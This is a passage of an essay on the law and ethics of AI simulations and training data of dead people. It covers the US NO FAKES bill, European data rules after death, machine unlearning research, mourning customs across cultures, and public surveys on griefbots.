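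The bill prohibits making an unauthorised replica available to the public and distributing services designed mainly to produce unauthorised replicas of specific people. A daughter who listens to a clone of her mother at home would not break it. An individual who publishes a replica would owe at least $5,000 for each work, and most companies $25,000. An online platform that made no good-faith effort to follow the bill's removal rules could owe up to $750,000 per work. Liability always requires knowledge or wilful avoidance of it, and platforms generally become liable only after receiving a notice.

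News, commentary, satire, parody, and historical or biographical portrayals are exempt. As in the state laws, a documentary loses its exemption if it falsely suggests an authentic recording, and here the maker's intention doesn't matter. An undisclosed passage like Bourdain's email would therefore be risky unless a court considered it negligible. Stating that a replica is AI-made is expressly not a defence, so *Dudesy*'s opening statement would not have protected it. A label could still help a documentary maker by preventing the false impression.

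The bill would also generally override state claims over replicas in expressive works, except those that existed on 2 January 2025. Tennessee's act would survive, as would California's AB 1836, which took effect one day before the cut-off. New York's amendment came eleven months after it, so any protection the amendment added for expressive works might not survive.

Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) reports support for the bill from YouTube, TikTok and more than 16,000 people who signed SAG-AFTRA's open letter. NetChoice, a technology trade group, fears that platforms will remove lawful material to avoid penalties. That is reasonable, because a platform risks a large payment if it wrongly keeps a satire online and usually risks nothing if it wrongly deletes one. The bill tries to restrain estates, which could owe at least $25,000 for knowingly sending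 a false takedown notice.

Complete Music Update (2026) reports that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects that performers could sign away their likenesses to studios or record labels under the bill. The bill limits a living adult's licence to ten years and requires a reasonably specific description of the uses. It sets no such time limit on licences that heirs sign, although heirs may not understand the performer's wishes as well as she did.

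Senator Marsha Blackburn tried to pass the bill on 30 September 2026 by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Ted Cruz objected, citing the risk to satire. Cruz had voted for the bill in committee (Chapman, 2026, *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor*). It had not become law by the end of October.

### Denmark and Britain

In 2025 the Danish government proposed changes to the Copyright Act that would let anyone object when others publish realistic digital imitations of their face, voice or other personal features, whether or not they have ever made money from them. The protection would last until 50 years after death, with exceptions for satire and parody. Chi Onwurah MP's *Personal Data (Digital Twin)*, a briefing for a British bill, treats the Danish changes as already law, but its short summary doesn't mention the protection after death.

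Britain has no general right of publicity. A celebrity can sue for passing off, which means misleading customers into thinking she endorsed a product, and performers have rights in recordings of their work. Neither clearly covers a new recording that only sounds like a dead singer. In 1999 the Court of Appeal refused to let the Elvis Presley estate's company register his name as a trade mark for toiletries. A London trader who sold "Elvisly Yours" souvenirs had challenged the applications, and the judges were unwilling to give celebrities a general monopoly over their names.

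Onwurah, a Labour MP, planned to present her bill on 9 September 2026 under the ten-minute rule, which lets backbenchers propose legislation in a short speech. Bills proposed this way seldom become law. Hers would ban "digital twins" made without the explicit consent of the person they simulate. Her provisional definition covers speech, knowledge, personality and interactive behaviour, so it would include most griefbots as well as voice clones. But she suggests exemptions for some purposes and people, including "deceased individuals".

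She gives no reason for exempting the dead, though a consent rule with no exemption would forbid most existing griefbots. But a complete exemption would let a company simulate the chemistry teacher against her wishes as soon as she died, which it could not lawfully do while she was alive. Parliament could prevent this by making a refusal given in life binding after death, and by requiring companies to ask the family only if the person left no instructions.

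### A voice with no commercial value

Suppose the former pupil with a grudge clones the chemistry teacher's voice from a video on her gardening blog. He posts a recording in which she appears to confess to stealing from the school. She never worked as a performer, and nobody would have paid to use her voice.

If she had lived in California or New York, her children would probably have no claim under the replica laws. Tennessee's act would protect her for at least ten years, and a court could order the pupil to take the recording down. Damages would be harder to get, because her voice had no market value and the pupil made no profit. China's Civil Code would let close relatives sue regardless of the voice's market value. In Britain, her children would have to rely on the platform's rules or, if the pupil had aimed the recording at them, on some other offence such as harassment.

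The gap exists because the right of publicity, as the law firm Wiley notes in *Is This Real?*, protects against *commercial* appropriation. That makes sense when a drinks company copies a famous singer's voice. But the teacher's children have lost no income. They object that people may believe their mother was a thief. Libel law normally covers that kind of harm, but it doesn't protect the dead.

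The NO FAKES bill would help the children more than most of these laws. Its $5,000 minimum in damages means they wouldn't have to prove what the voice was worth, and if they won, the pupil would have to pay their reasonable legal fees. They could also demand that the platform remove the recording. But the protection would normally end after ten years, since few families keep using a dead mother's voice commercially.

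Requiring continued use makes sense for a commercial right, because it lets others use voices that nobody is exploiting. But it is a poor test of whether a family still cares about a private person. Children who left their mother's voice alone out of respect would lose control of it, though they could have renewed that control by licensing the voice for advertisements. Legislators could instead give everyone a fixed period of protection against realistic fakes presented as genuine, with a minimum award that doesn't depend on fame. Thirty years would cover most of the period when people who knew the teacher might hear the recording and believe it.

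## The data of the dead in AI training

Laws on voice and likeness apply when somebody imitates a dead person. They rarely apply earlier, when a developer copies that person's writing to train a general model. A developer did this with the chemistry teacher's gardening blog years ago, and the training produced nothing her children could find and complain about.

Every large language model is trained partly on text by people who have since died, from novelists to people who posted product reviews. Developers seldom asked living writers for permission either, but a living writer can often object by submitting a form.

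### What a model keeps

Like fine-tuning a griefbot, general training adjusts a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, but each passage changes them only slightly. The teacher's post about growing tulips in clay shifts numbers that thousands of other gardening posts also shift. Its lasting effect is mostly general, such as an association between tulips and good drainage, and the model would be almost the same without it.

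Models also memorise some text word for word. To test for this, researchers give a model a short extract, *x*, and calculate the probability that it will continue exactly as the original does. Models handle text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For a continuation of 50 tokens, the probability is

*p*(*y*₁ | *x*) × *p*(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × … × *p*(*y*₅₀ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*₄₉).

If the model gives each correct token a probability of 90 percent, the whole passage has a probability of only about half a percent. For the passage to have a 50 percent chance, the average must be about 98.6 percent per token. A model that has learned only an author's style won't reach that average over many passages.

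In 2025 A. Feder Cooper and colleagues applied a test of this kind to books and found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* almost entirely, but not most of the other books they tested. Popularity probably explains much of the difference, since models memorise text more readily when it appears many times in the training data, and people often quote Orwell. A blog that appeared once is much less likely to be memorised, though a phone number copied across several pages might be.

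### Why removal is hard

Suppose a dead teacher's children ask a developer to remove her blog from a trained model. The developer can delete its stored copy, but the blog's influence is spread across the model's parameters and can't be deleted separately. The only certain method is to retrain the model from scratch without the blog, which can cost many millions of dollars. About 60 million people die every year, so retraining for each such request could quickly become impractical.

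Researchers have therefore looked for cheaper methods, called machine unlearning. A common one trains the model further to make the unwanted text less probable while trying to preserve everything else. In 2025, Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues showed that compressing a model can undo much of this unlearning. Models treated with methods designed to preserve their other abilities kept, on average, 21 percent of the knowledge they were supposed to lose. When the researchers rounded the models' parameters, a routine way to make models cheaper to run, the figure rose to 83 percent. Unlearning had changed the parameters so little that they often rounded to the same values as before.

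In another test from 2025, Weijia Shi and colleagues compared eight unlearning methods. Most could suppress memorised passages to some extent, but they also damaged the model's general abilities and worked poorly when requests came one after another, which is discouraging for any company that expects a steady stream of them.

A developer can instead filter the model's output. This may stop the model from reproducing a passage, but filters are crude. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write the name "David Mayer", and OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. The people ChatGPT could not name included a theatre historian who had died the year before.

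*Towards Post-mortem Data Management Principles for Generative AI* (Van Kempen, Jarin and Georgiou, 2025) proposes that when an heir asks for deletion, a company should erase the dead person's data within 30 days and remove its influence from AI models on a similar timescale. The deadline for erasing the data is reasonable, but no one can currently promise to remove the data's influence from a large model on that schedule. A developer can much more easily leave the person's text out of the next model, so an objection is most useful before a training run begins.

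### European data law after a death

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives living Europeans rights to see their personal data, have it erased in some circumstances and object to certain uses. Recital 27 excludes the dead but allows member states to make their own rules for dead people's data. A developer's duties may therefore shrink when a user dies, even though it still holds the same messages.

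A 2016 French law lets anyone leave instructions on whether companies should keep, erase or pass on their data after death, and name a person to carry them out. A company cannot override these instructions in its terms of service. If the person left none, the heirs may obtain the information they need to settle the estate. They may also close accounts and object to further processing of the data. Heirs could use this right to object to AI training, if they find out about it in time.

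Since 2018 Italy has let a wider group exercise a dead person's data rights: people with an interest of their own, the dead person's agents, and anyone with family reasons that deserve protection. A user can forbid this for an online service by giving the provider a specific written statement. In 2021 a court in Milan relied on the Italian provision when it ordered Apple to help the parents of a young chef who had died in a car crash. They wanted to recover the photographs, videos and recipes on his account and make something in his memory.

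Denmark keeps data protection in force for ten years after a death. Other countries have no specific rule. The European Law Institute's *Panel 4* (2025) summarises a 2025 conference session at which Régis Chatellier of the French data regulator pointed out how widely national laws differ. A company with users in all these countries could face an objection from a French widow that a widow in another country has no right to make.

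Germany's best-known case was decided under inheritance law rather than data protection law. A train killed a 15-year-old girl in Berlin in 2012, and her parents wanted to read her Facebook messages to learn whether she had taken her own life. Green recounts in *Who owns our digital afterlife?* that Facebook refused, citing her privacy and that of the people who had written to her. In 2018 Germany's highest civil court ruled for the parents, reasoning that heirs may read the contents of an account just as they may read letters and diaries. Facebook then gave them a file of more than 14,000 pages, but the court ruled in 2020 that they were entitled to use the account itself.

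Some scholars would extend privacy law to cover the dead. Conti argues that data protection should cover them because digital remains, like bodily remains, are bound up with a person's identity and dignity. In *Postmortem Privacy*, Allen and Rothman (2024) dispute the usual view that privacy rights end at death. They write that American lawyers have repeated this doctrine for nearly 130 years, although practice departed from it early on.

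### The Model Rules

Members of the European Law Institute, an association of lawyers and scholars that drafts proposals for legislators, approved the *Model Rules on Succession and Access to Digital Remains* in July 2026. Norris (2026), in *European Law Institute*, announced their publication in October. The rules have no legal force until a legislature adopts them, and each country would have to adopt much of their content separately because the EU has no general power over inheritance law.

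The European Law Institute's *ELI Approves Groundbreaking Model Rules on Succession and Access to Digital Remains* (2026) explains that the rules mainly distinguish digital assets with economic value from personal digital remains. Assets such as cryptocurrency pass to the heirs like other property. Personal digital remains, which are closely connected with the person's identity, privacy and dignity, do not pass to the heirs, who can have at most a right of access to them.

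The dead person's own decision comes first. Edina Harbinja, a law professor at Birmingham who helped lead the drafting, told Green that heirs would have access to personal remains "if the deceased hasn't made a decision". Where valuable and private material are mixed, a set procedure protects privacy and carries out the person's wishes before anything passes to the heirs. If the teacher's blog earned advertising money and its drafts folder held her diary, her children could inherit the income without automatically getting the diary. Under the European Law Institute's *ELI Model Rules on Succession and Access to Digital Remains*, these provisions would override a provider's contract with the user if a legislature enacted them.

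The parents in Berlin would probably have won under the Model Rules too, but for a different reason. The German court treated the account as something they inherited. Under the Model Rules, a clear refusal from their 15-year-old daughter would have kept them out, but nothing suggests that she had left instructions.

The institute's summary says the rules also cover AI-generated representations of dead people, and University of Birmingham's *New Model Rules mark meaningful step towards digital inheritance laws* confirms that they include "deadbots". Neither source mentions training. A right of access is also poorly suited to controlling training, because it determines who may see the teacher's messages, and a provider that trains on them already has them. A legislature that adopts the rules should also give heirs the power to object to further use, as French heirs can.

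Another weakness is the reliance on recorded wishes, which Danguolė Bublienė, president of Lithuania's Supreme Court, stressed at the 2025 session. Few people record their wishes. *Digital remains and post-mortem privacy in the UK* (2025), a survey of 1,766 adults, found that people wanted control over their digital remains but were largely unaware of the tools for exercising it. The default will therefore decide the matter in most families. It favours heirs, although Harbinja's own research found that people want to give access to those they trust, who are not always their heirs.

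American law protects correspondents more strictly on this point. An early model statute gave executors nearly the same access as the dead user had, which, as *Privacy in Death* points out, could expose messages from people who had never expected a stranger to read them. States then adopted a revised version. Missouri's version, reproduced by Counsel Stack, ordinarily lets an executor get a catalogue of the messages a person sent and received, but not their content. The catalogue would show that the teacher had an account with a bank, but it contains no message text that could be used for training.

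### A novelist's books

The fantasy writer Terry Pratchett died in March 2015. He had asked for his unfinished work to be destroyed, and in 2017 the manager of his estate had a steamroller run over the hard drive that held it, so no developer will ever train on those drafts. His published novels stay in copyright in Britain until the end of 2085, but anyone, including an AI developer, can buy or pirate a copy.

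Pratchett had no realistic chance to object to AI training on his books. A 2019 EU directive, adopted after his death, lets companies mine lawfully accessible works unless the rights holder has reserved that use. His estate can now make that reservation, which may keep the books out of future models but doesn't affect copies that a company mined earlier.

An estate can also sue over the use of a dead person's writing in training, and is far better placed to do so than the person's other relatives. In June 2025 an American judge held that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that its collection of pirated copies was not. The company agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, to rights holders, who include heirs. Memorisation may matter more in Europe. In November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained unlawful copies of song lyrics they had memorised. A week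 earlier, an English judge had ruled that an image generator was not an infringing copy, because it did not store the pictures used to train it.

Copyright lets heirs control the use of a dead author's sentences, whatever the author wanted. In 2024 the publisher HarperCollins offered some authors $2,500 a book for a three-year licence to train AI. A novelist's heirs could accept or refuse such an offer against the novelist's wishes. Most writers, unlike Pratchett, don't leave behind someone who will make sure their wishes are carried out.

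### A memorialised account

Suppose a woman died in 2019, leaving a Facebook profile with ten years of public posts. Her brother had the account memorialised, which preserves it as a place for friends to remember her. She had named him as her legacy contact, so he can change her profile picture, answer friend requests and have the account removed. He cannot log in as her or read her messages.

In May 2025 Meta began training its models on the public posts and comments of adult users in the EU, after notifying them and offering a form for objections. When it announced the plan, Meta said that it would leave out private messages between friends and family and the accounts of minors, but it did not mention the dead. The woman had died years before the announcement, so she could not object. In France her heirs could have objected for her, and in Italy her brother probably could have. In a country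 without a law that allowed this, his surest way to keep her posts out of the training data was to have her profile deleted before training began, which would also have destroyed the memorial.

X presents a similar problem. Since November 2024, its terms have expressly allowed it to train AI models on what users post, and National Law Review warns that this can include the accounts of people who have died. Living users can switch off some of this training in their settings. Van Kempen and colleagues report that X will deactivate a dead user's account at the family's request but will not give anyone access to it. Relatives therefore have no authorized way to change the setting.

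Google's rules may unintentionally protect the dead. Panagopoulos (2026), in *Τι συμβαίνει στην ψηφιακή μας ζωή όταν πεθάνουμε;*, explains that users can name up to ten people to be notified when an account becomes inactive, and choose what each may download. The company may delete a personal account after two years without activity, so a family unaware of the rule could lose every photograph in it.

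Chatbot accounts are the newest kind of digital remains, and they often contain the most candid material. Van Kempen and colleagues reviewed the policies of several AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Character.AI and Replika. They found controls for living users, such as OpenAI's option to keep conversations out of training, but no arrangements for a user's death. If a man discusses his cancer with ChatGPT for a year without opting out and then dies, OpenAI still has permission to train on those conversations, and his widow has no obvious way to withdraw it.

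Nobody has published a reliable count of dead users across platforms. The best-known estimate is a 2019 projection by Carl Öhman and David Watson, based on Facebook's user numbers and United Nations mortality data. If no one had joined after 2018, at least 1.4 billion users would die before 2100, and the dead would outnumber the living on the site by about 2070. With continued growth, the number of dead users could reach 4.9 billion. Both figures depend on Facebook lasting the century, which few companies do, but they suggest that dead people's posts will become a large share of what a social network owns.

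### Messages uploaded by a son

The teacher's son wants to know what his mother's last year was like. She had named him her Apple legacy contact, so after her death he used an access key and her death certificate to download her messages. He uploads them to a general chatbot and asks for a summary. He isn't building a griefbot, and he has never looked at the setting that allows the chatbot's developer to train on his conversations.

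His mother could have objected while she was alive by declining to name a legacy contact or by leaving a note. Under the Model Rules, a recorded refusal should have stopped Apple from giving him the messages, but he could still have read them on her unlocked phone. His sister could object once she learns what he has done, but in much of Europe she could not invoke any data right of her mother's.

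In one of the messages, a friend told the teacher about her own son's addiction. The friend is alive, so the GDPR still protects what she wrote about herself, and it protects her son too. The regulation's exemption for purely personal activities probably covers the teacher's son, but it does not cover the company. The friend could demand that the company erase her words and stop using them, but nobody has told her about the upload, and she would have to act before the next training run.

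If her message enters the training data once, the risk that the model will repeat it is small. The risk grows if the son pastes the same archive into 30 conversations and the company fails to remove the duplicates. Her complaint doesn't depend on this risk, because she confided in one person and a company has used her message to improve a product.

The company can answer the son's question by summarising the messages without also training on them. Software can recognise an exported message archive fairly easily from its names and timestamps, and a developer would lose very little by excluding all such archives from training. Asking the son to confirm that everyone in the archive agreed would be a weaker safeguard, since he would tick the box whether or not they had.

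### What the living gain

A rule that required each dead person's permission would exclude nearly everything written before 1930 from AI training, because nearly everyone who wrote it is dead and none of them agreed to this use. In late 2025, researchers including the economic historian Hans-Joachim Voth described Ranke-4B, a family of models trained only on text from before chosen dates, such as 1913. Historians can question the 1913 model about Europe's future without getting answers shaped by the First World War. It is hard to name anyone this harms, and ordinary models trained without the writing of the dead would lack most of what people have thought.

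AI systems for small languages may depend even more on data from the dead, because the most fluent speakers are often the oldest. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, built speech recognition for its language partly to transcribe decades of recorded interviews with elders, many of whom have died. It has refused to hand the recordings to large technology companies and licenses its data on terms meant to benefit Māori. The elders did not consent to speech recognition, but the people deciding for them belong to the community they were speaking to, which would not be true of a foreign company that copied the recordings from the internet.

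Medical researchers can often get people's permission to use their data after death. The half a million volunteers in UK Biobank, a British health study, agreed when they joined that researchers could keep using their data and samples after they died. This matters because a study of fatal disease that dropped people when they died would lose its most important cases. American privacy rules protect identifiable medical records for 50 years after a death but make an exception for research on the dead, so records can have long protection and still be used in research.

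A person could donate messages or photographs in the same way. Van Kempen and colleagues would require a written agreement that states the purpose and perhaps a time limit of five or ten years, and would forbid the use of donated data for targeted advertising, political persuasion or misleading clones. Deleting the data when the limit expires would not remove a model already trained on it, so the agreement should also specify when the developer must retire the model. A donor also cannot give away what her friends wrote to her. She could donate only her own messages, with names removed, but "I'm so sorry about the diagnosis" still reveals something about the friend who received it.

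Surveys collected by Van Kempen and colleagues suggest that many people would not donate their data to a company. In a survey of 2,749 people in Japan, only about a fifth would allow commercial use of their data after death, even if they were paid while alive. Many preferred to have their data deleted.

The same paper would let heirs inherit the monetary value of a person's data without seeing the data itself. This keeps the data private from the family but gives them a reason to sell what the dead person might have wanted erased. Harbinja rejects treating personal remains as property because she thinks it treats the person as a commodity. Her position is safer for private messages, since heirs would also be selling other people's confidences, but it would be excessive for a novelist's published books, which were already for sale.

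*From bones to bytes* compares the coming demand for digital remains with the nineteenth-century demand for corpses, which grave robbers supplied to medical schools. Britain ended that trade with the Anatomy Act of 1832, which let anatomists dissect people who had died in workhouses and hospitals if no relative claimed the body. The burden moved from the recently buried to poor people with no one to claim them. A system that trains on every dead person's account unless an heir objects would have much the same effect. It would take the private words of people who left nobody to object, while sparing those with attentive families and lawyers.

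## Which conventions of respect should bind developers and models

No law described so far covers how a chatbot should answer a widow on the day after her husband's funeral. Her neighbours would follow custom and not joke about him, ask about his debts or try to sell her anything. Such customs vary between families as well as between countries, so a developer with users in many countries has to decide which customs its model should follow.

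### Five customs and the reasons for them

Honoring a dead person's stated wishes has the clearest justification. It respects interests the person had while alive, and it lets other people trust that their own wishes will be honored. Few people think the convention is absolute. Franz Kafka asked his friend Max Brod to burn his manuscripts, but Brod published *The Trial* in 1925, the year after Kafka died, and most readers are glad he did. Brod's example does little to justify simulating someone who refused, though, because a griefbot would generate new sentences rather than preserve ones the person wrote.

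Many people leave no stated wishes to follow. In a survey of 5,000 American adults by the estate-planning company Trust & Will, 56 percent had no will or other estate document, and 27 percent had never discussed their end-of-life wishes with loved ones and did not plan to (LoCastro, 2026, *2026 Estate Planning Report*). Presumably even fewer people leave instructions about AI.

Diogenes Laertius credited the rule against speaking ill of the dead to Chilon of Sparta, which would date it to the sixth century BCE. Dead people cannot answer an accusation, and their relatives are least able to do so in the first days after the death. These reasons are weaker when the dead person was powerful. When Margaret Thatcher died in 2013, the journalist Glenn Greenwald argued that if her critics stayed silent, her admirers' praise would go unchallenged. A model should answer questions about a politician's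 failures, even on the day of the death, but it shouldn't bring them up when a friend of the politician wants help with a condolence card.

Restraint toward people in mourning gives them some peace and protects them from decisions they may regret. In 1995 the US Supreme Court upheld a Florida rule that barred lawyers from soliciting victims or their relatives by mail for 30 days after an accident. A griefbot company could accept a similar limit on approaching the bereaved, who could still contact the company themselves.

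People also confide in others because they expect secrecy, and many would say less if that secrecy ended at death. The Declaration of Geneva, a modern version of the Hippocratic oath, commits doctors to respecting a patient's secrets "even after the patient has died". The psychiatrist Martin Orne caused an uproar in 1991 when it emerged that he had given tapes of the poet Anne Sexton's therapy sessions to her biographer. Sexton's daughter, her literary executor, had agreed, but Orne's critics thought she had no right to release her mother's secrets.

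Some groups care more than others about keeping their messages private after death. Trust & Will's *Expanding the Definition of Legacy* reports that 45 percent of non-white respondents wanted this, compared with 28 percent of white respondents. A developer that set its default to suit the majority would expose the messages of many of the people who care most about privacy.

Leaving decisions to kin makes sense because relatives usually know the person best and have the most to lose. But the Flickr Foundation's *Death is not an edge case*, which draws on conversations about digital legacies, warns that a person's birth family is not always the right choice. A gay man whose parents disowned him may well prefer a friend. *Beloved Afterlives* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) proposes that anyone a simulation affects should be able to seek notice, review, correction or partial removal, without each person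 having an equal veto. Under this rule, the chemistry teacher's son could have his own messages removed from his sister's griefbot without shutting it down.

Shi and DiFranzo examined the public documents of 93 systems that simulate or commemorate the dead, or provide tools for doing so. For 82 of them, the documents gave little information about how to object or seek redress. Some may have better procedures that they don't publish, but a relative of the dead person who has no account can't use a procedure he has never heard of. They also point out that consent given once may not cover later changes. Someone who approves a griefbot in 2026 has not necessarily approved the model that replaces it in 2031, or the griefbot's transfer to a cousin.

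### Disagreement between communities and within them

In many Aboriginal communities, people stop saying the name of someone who has died and put away pictures and recordings of them for a time. In parts of central Australia, people who share the name may use a substitute, such as Kumanjayi. Australian broadcasters commonly warn Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander viewers that a programme may contain images or voices of people who have died.

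The length of this period varies, and families can make exceptions. After the Yolŋu singer Gurrumul died in July 2017, newspapers called him Dr G. Yunupingu. His family later allowed the public use of his name and image, and the documentary *Gurrumul* reached cinemas in 2018. Torres Strait Islanders have their own customs, including the tombstone opening, a celebration at which a family unveils the headstone, often a year or more after the burial. Eddie Mabo, the Torres Strait Islander who led Australia's most famous land rights case, died in 1992, and Australians say his name every year on Mabo Day.

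A model that refused to name any dead Indigenous Australian couldn't help a student writing about Mabo, and it wouldn't help a grieving family either, because they need restraint about one person for a limited time. The model should follow a family's public request if it can find one, and use any substitute name the request gives. Generating a new video of the person during the mourning period would probably be a much worse breach than printing their name.

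Chinese traditions include speaking to the dead, which may offer a partial precedent for griefbots. Index on Censorship notes that the philosopher Alexis Elder compares griefbots with a ritual that the Confucian thinker Xunzi described in the third century BCE. A living person, often a grandson, played the dead ancestor, sitting in the ancestor's place and accepting food and drink. Xunzi wrote that the educated understood such rites as a human practice, while common people thought they were serving spirits. The ritual had safeguards that a griefbot lacks, since it took place in front of the family and came to an end.

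Spitale and Germani expect AI simulations of the dead to feel more natural in cultures that keep up contact with ancestors than in secular Western ones. They cite a Chinese engineer who said he had helped more than 600 families "achieve reunion" with their dead for the Tomb-Sweeping Festival, when people visit and clean family graves. Others in China are wary. Huang (2026), in *The Appeal Mechanism, Ethical Dilemma and Value Guidance of AI Resurrection*, welcomes the idea of a simulated Confucius explaining his views on education, and mentions a memorial service where an AI version of the surgeon Wu Mengchao interacted with mourners. But Huang wants developers to respect the dead person's wishes and the family's feelings, and objects to turning the dead into entertainment or merchandise.

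Westerners are divided too. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026) quotes a Character.AI user who compared chatbots of the dead to the ancient habit of "talking at graves". Another user called a chatbot of a dead child "nasty as hell".

Jewish and Islamic authorities have argued for centuries about contact with the dead and images of people, and their arguments bear on AI. The Book of Deuteronomy forbids consulting the dead. A strict rabbi might extend this to griefbots, while a lenient one could answer that a user who knows she is typing to software is not consulting the dead. The Talmud sets limits on grief, with three days for weeping, seven for lamenting and thirty for going without haircuts and pressed clothes. It says God tells those who mourn longer that they are not more compassionate than he is. A griefbot that encourages daily visits for a year fits badly with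 that advice, though Jews commonly say a memorial prayer for a parent for eleven months and mark each anniversary of the death.

A well-known saying of Muhammad forbids insulting the dead. Muslim scholars disagree more about pictures. In the early twentieth century Muhammad Bakhit al-Muti'i, a Grand Mufti of Egypt, defended photography, arguing that a camera only captures a reflection that God has already made. The Saudi scholar Ibn Baz, who died in 1999, rejected most photographs of living beings. Bakhit's defence does not easily extend to AI, because a generated video of a dead father shows a moment that never happened. Someone who accepts family photographs could therefore consistently reject the video. Islam has no single authority whose rulings bind all believers, so a model that states flatly that "Islam forbids this" would be wrong about many Muslims. It should describe the main positions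 and suggest that the user ask a scholar they trust.

### What surveys show

Masaki Iwasaki, a legal scholar at Seoul National University, tested how much a dead person's wishes affect public opinion. In August 2023, 222 American adults read about Catherine, a woman in her twenties who dies in a car crash. Her friends consider paying a company to recreate her as a "virtual android" from her texts, recordings and videos. Participants rated how acceptable this would be if nobody knew what Catherine wanted, and then if her parents agreed. Next, Iwasaki told about half of them, chosen at random, that Catherine had agreed to it, and told the rest that she had refused.

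| What participants knew | Unacceptable | Neutral | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows her wishes | 77% | 12% | 11% |
| Nobody knows her wishes, but her parents agree | 57% | 16% | 27% |
| She refused | 89% | 8% | 3% |
| She agreed | 25% | 17% | 58% |

Far more people accepted simulating Catherine when she had agreed to it than when her parents had, but a quarter still objected even with her agreement. When asked to imagine themselves in her place, 59 percent said they would not want to be simulated and 28 percent said they would. Only 17 percent would agree to have a daughter simulated.

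Iwasaki tentatively concludes that the law should forbid simulation unless the person opted in, and supports this with a simple model. Let *b* be what a person gains or loses by being simulated, *f* what those close to her gain or lose, and *e* the effort of recording a decision. Anyone whose *b* lies between −*e* and *e* won't bother to record one. The choice of rule matters only for these silent people, whom others could simulate under opt-out. If *Y* people would opt in and *N* would opt out, the advantage of opt-in over opt-out is

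−Σ(*b* + *f*) − *e*(*Y* − *N*),

where the sum covers the silent people. The second part favours opt-in if objectors outnumber supporters, as they did in the survey, because fewer people then have to fill in a form.

The first part is less certain. In the model, people are silent because they don't much care, so *b* is small and the result depends largely on *f*. Iwasaki expects relatives to gain little from simulating someone who would have disliked it. A daughter whose mother was merely indifferent might gain a lot, though, which would favour opt-out. But real people are often silent about things that matter to them. Among the Americans in LoCastro's report who had not discussed their wishes and did not plan to, 21 percent found the topic scary or uncomfortable. Some of them may strongly object to simulation without having said so.

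The experiment is better evidence about friends and strangers than about families, because Catherine's friends, not her children, wanted the android. Participants judged whether it was acceptable to society, not whether the law should stop it. The sample was small, and no comparison group rated the story a second time without learning her wishes. Still, a gap of 55 percentage points is too large to attribute to chance.

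In a 2026 Canadian poll, 75 percent of respondents did not want an AI chatbot to capture their partner's memories and personality after death, according to CTV News' *AI ghosts are a tool of our age*. Now Toronto's *Would you talk to an AI version of a loved one* reports that in Ontario the figure was 76 percent, and only 6 percent said they would want to keep chatting with a digital version of a loved one. The poll came from Willful, which sells online wills, and neither outlet gives the sample size.

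Most people answering such questions have never used a griefbot, and experience can change a person's view in either direction. The Colorado participants mostly liked what the researchers had expected them to find creepy. Rebecca Nolan, a Canadian who lost her father at 14, trained a chatbot with his cloned voice for a radio documentary and told CTV News that she regretted it. The chatbot invented a camping trip, and she argued with it. She used to talk to her father in her head, but now feels as if he "lives inside of a computer". CTV News also cites a survey by the company Empathy that found grieving people more willing than the general population to consider AI tools. Polls of the general public may therefore understate how many mourners want a griefbot.

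Only a few surveys repeat similar questions every year. Choice Mutual (2026), an American insurance seller, polled 1,516 people about funerals and compared the results with those of its 2025 survey. The share who wanted their loved ones to make a digital memorial rose from 39 to 58 percent, while comfort with livestreamed funerals fell from 45 to 40 percent. A rise of 19 points in a year is suspiciously large, and different wording or a different sample could explain part of it. In the 2026 survey, 79 percent called grief technology creepy and 18 percent would consider cloning a loved one's voice. There is no earlier figure for voice cloning.

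TechRadar's *AI Ghosts* reports that 27 percent of people born between 1982 and 1996 thought access to an avatar could ease grief, while 2 percent of those born before 1946 viewed the idea positively. Acceptance may grow as younger generations replace older ones, unless younger people become warier as they age.

### Majority opinion, moral reasons and community custom

One answer is that developers should follow whatever customs most people now accept. This is democratic and fairly easy to measure, and it stops a few engineers from imposing their own taste on everyone. It also has a serious weakness, because a majority can accept a grave wrong to someone outside it. Truganini, an Aboriginal Tasmanian woman who died in 1876, had feared that scientists would take her body and asked for her ashes to be scattered at sea. Instead, scientists dug up her skeleton, and the Tasmanian Museum in Hobart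 displayed it from 1904 to 1947. Her community carried out her wish in 1976. Most of the museum's visitors in 1910 might well have approved of the display, but their approval would not have made it less wrong to treat her that way.

Another answer is to enforce only customs that have a moral reason outsiders can also accept. Under this rule, displaying Truganini's skeleton would be wrong, and developers could ignore mere squeamishness. But many customs are binding only because a community observes them. Herodotus tells how the Persian king Darius asked some Greeks what he would have to pay them to eat their dead fathers, then asked the Callatiae, an Indian people who did eat theirs, what they would take to burn them. Both groups were horrified. Both had the same duty to honour their fathers, but that duty alone doesn't determine whether to burn the dead or eat them.

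A defender of this view can reply that needlessly insulting people is wrong everywhere and that local custom determines what counts as an insult. That explains why outsiders should respect a family's request not to name a dead relative. But the same reasoning also covers harmful customs, such as a family's practice of never mentioning a dead father's violence. A daughter who asks a chatbot for help writing about that violence should get that help, because her need to describe her own life outweighs the insult her relatives feel.

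The customs of a dead person's own community are not always a fair guide to how to treat her. She probably expected people to follow them, but people also leave communities, or stay and quietly disagree. If a woman abandoned a strict religious upbringing and her parents told a chatbot to present her as devout on a memorial page, following her community's customs would misrepresent her. A model would also have to guess which community someone belonged to, often from little more than a surname, and its guesses would sometimes insult people.

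Moral reasons should set a few duties that hold everywhere, and custom should be treated as evidence of what a particular person or family would find respectful. That evidence should come from what they have said or done, and a person's own statements should outweigh her community's habits. Polls can then help with the remaining questions, mainly how to treat people who said nothing about their wishes. Iwasaki's results support requiring permission before friends or strangers simulate such a person. They are a poor reason to stop a daughter from talking privately to a simulation of her mother, because other people's disapproval is not enough to forbid a private conversation.

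### Norms that change

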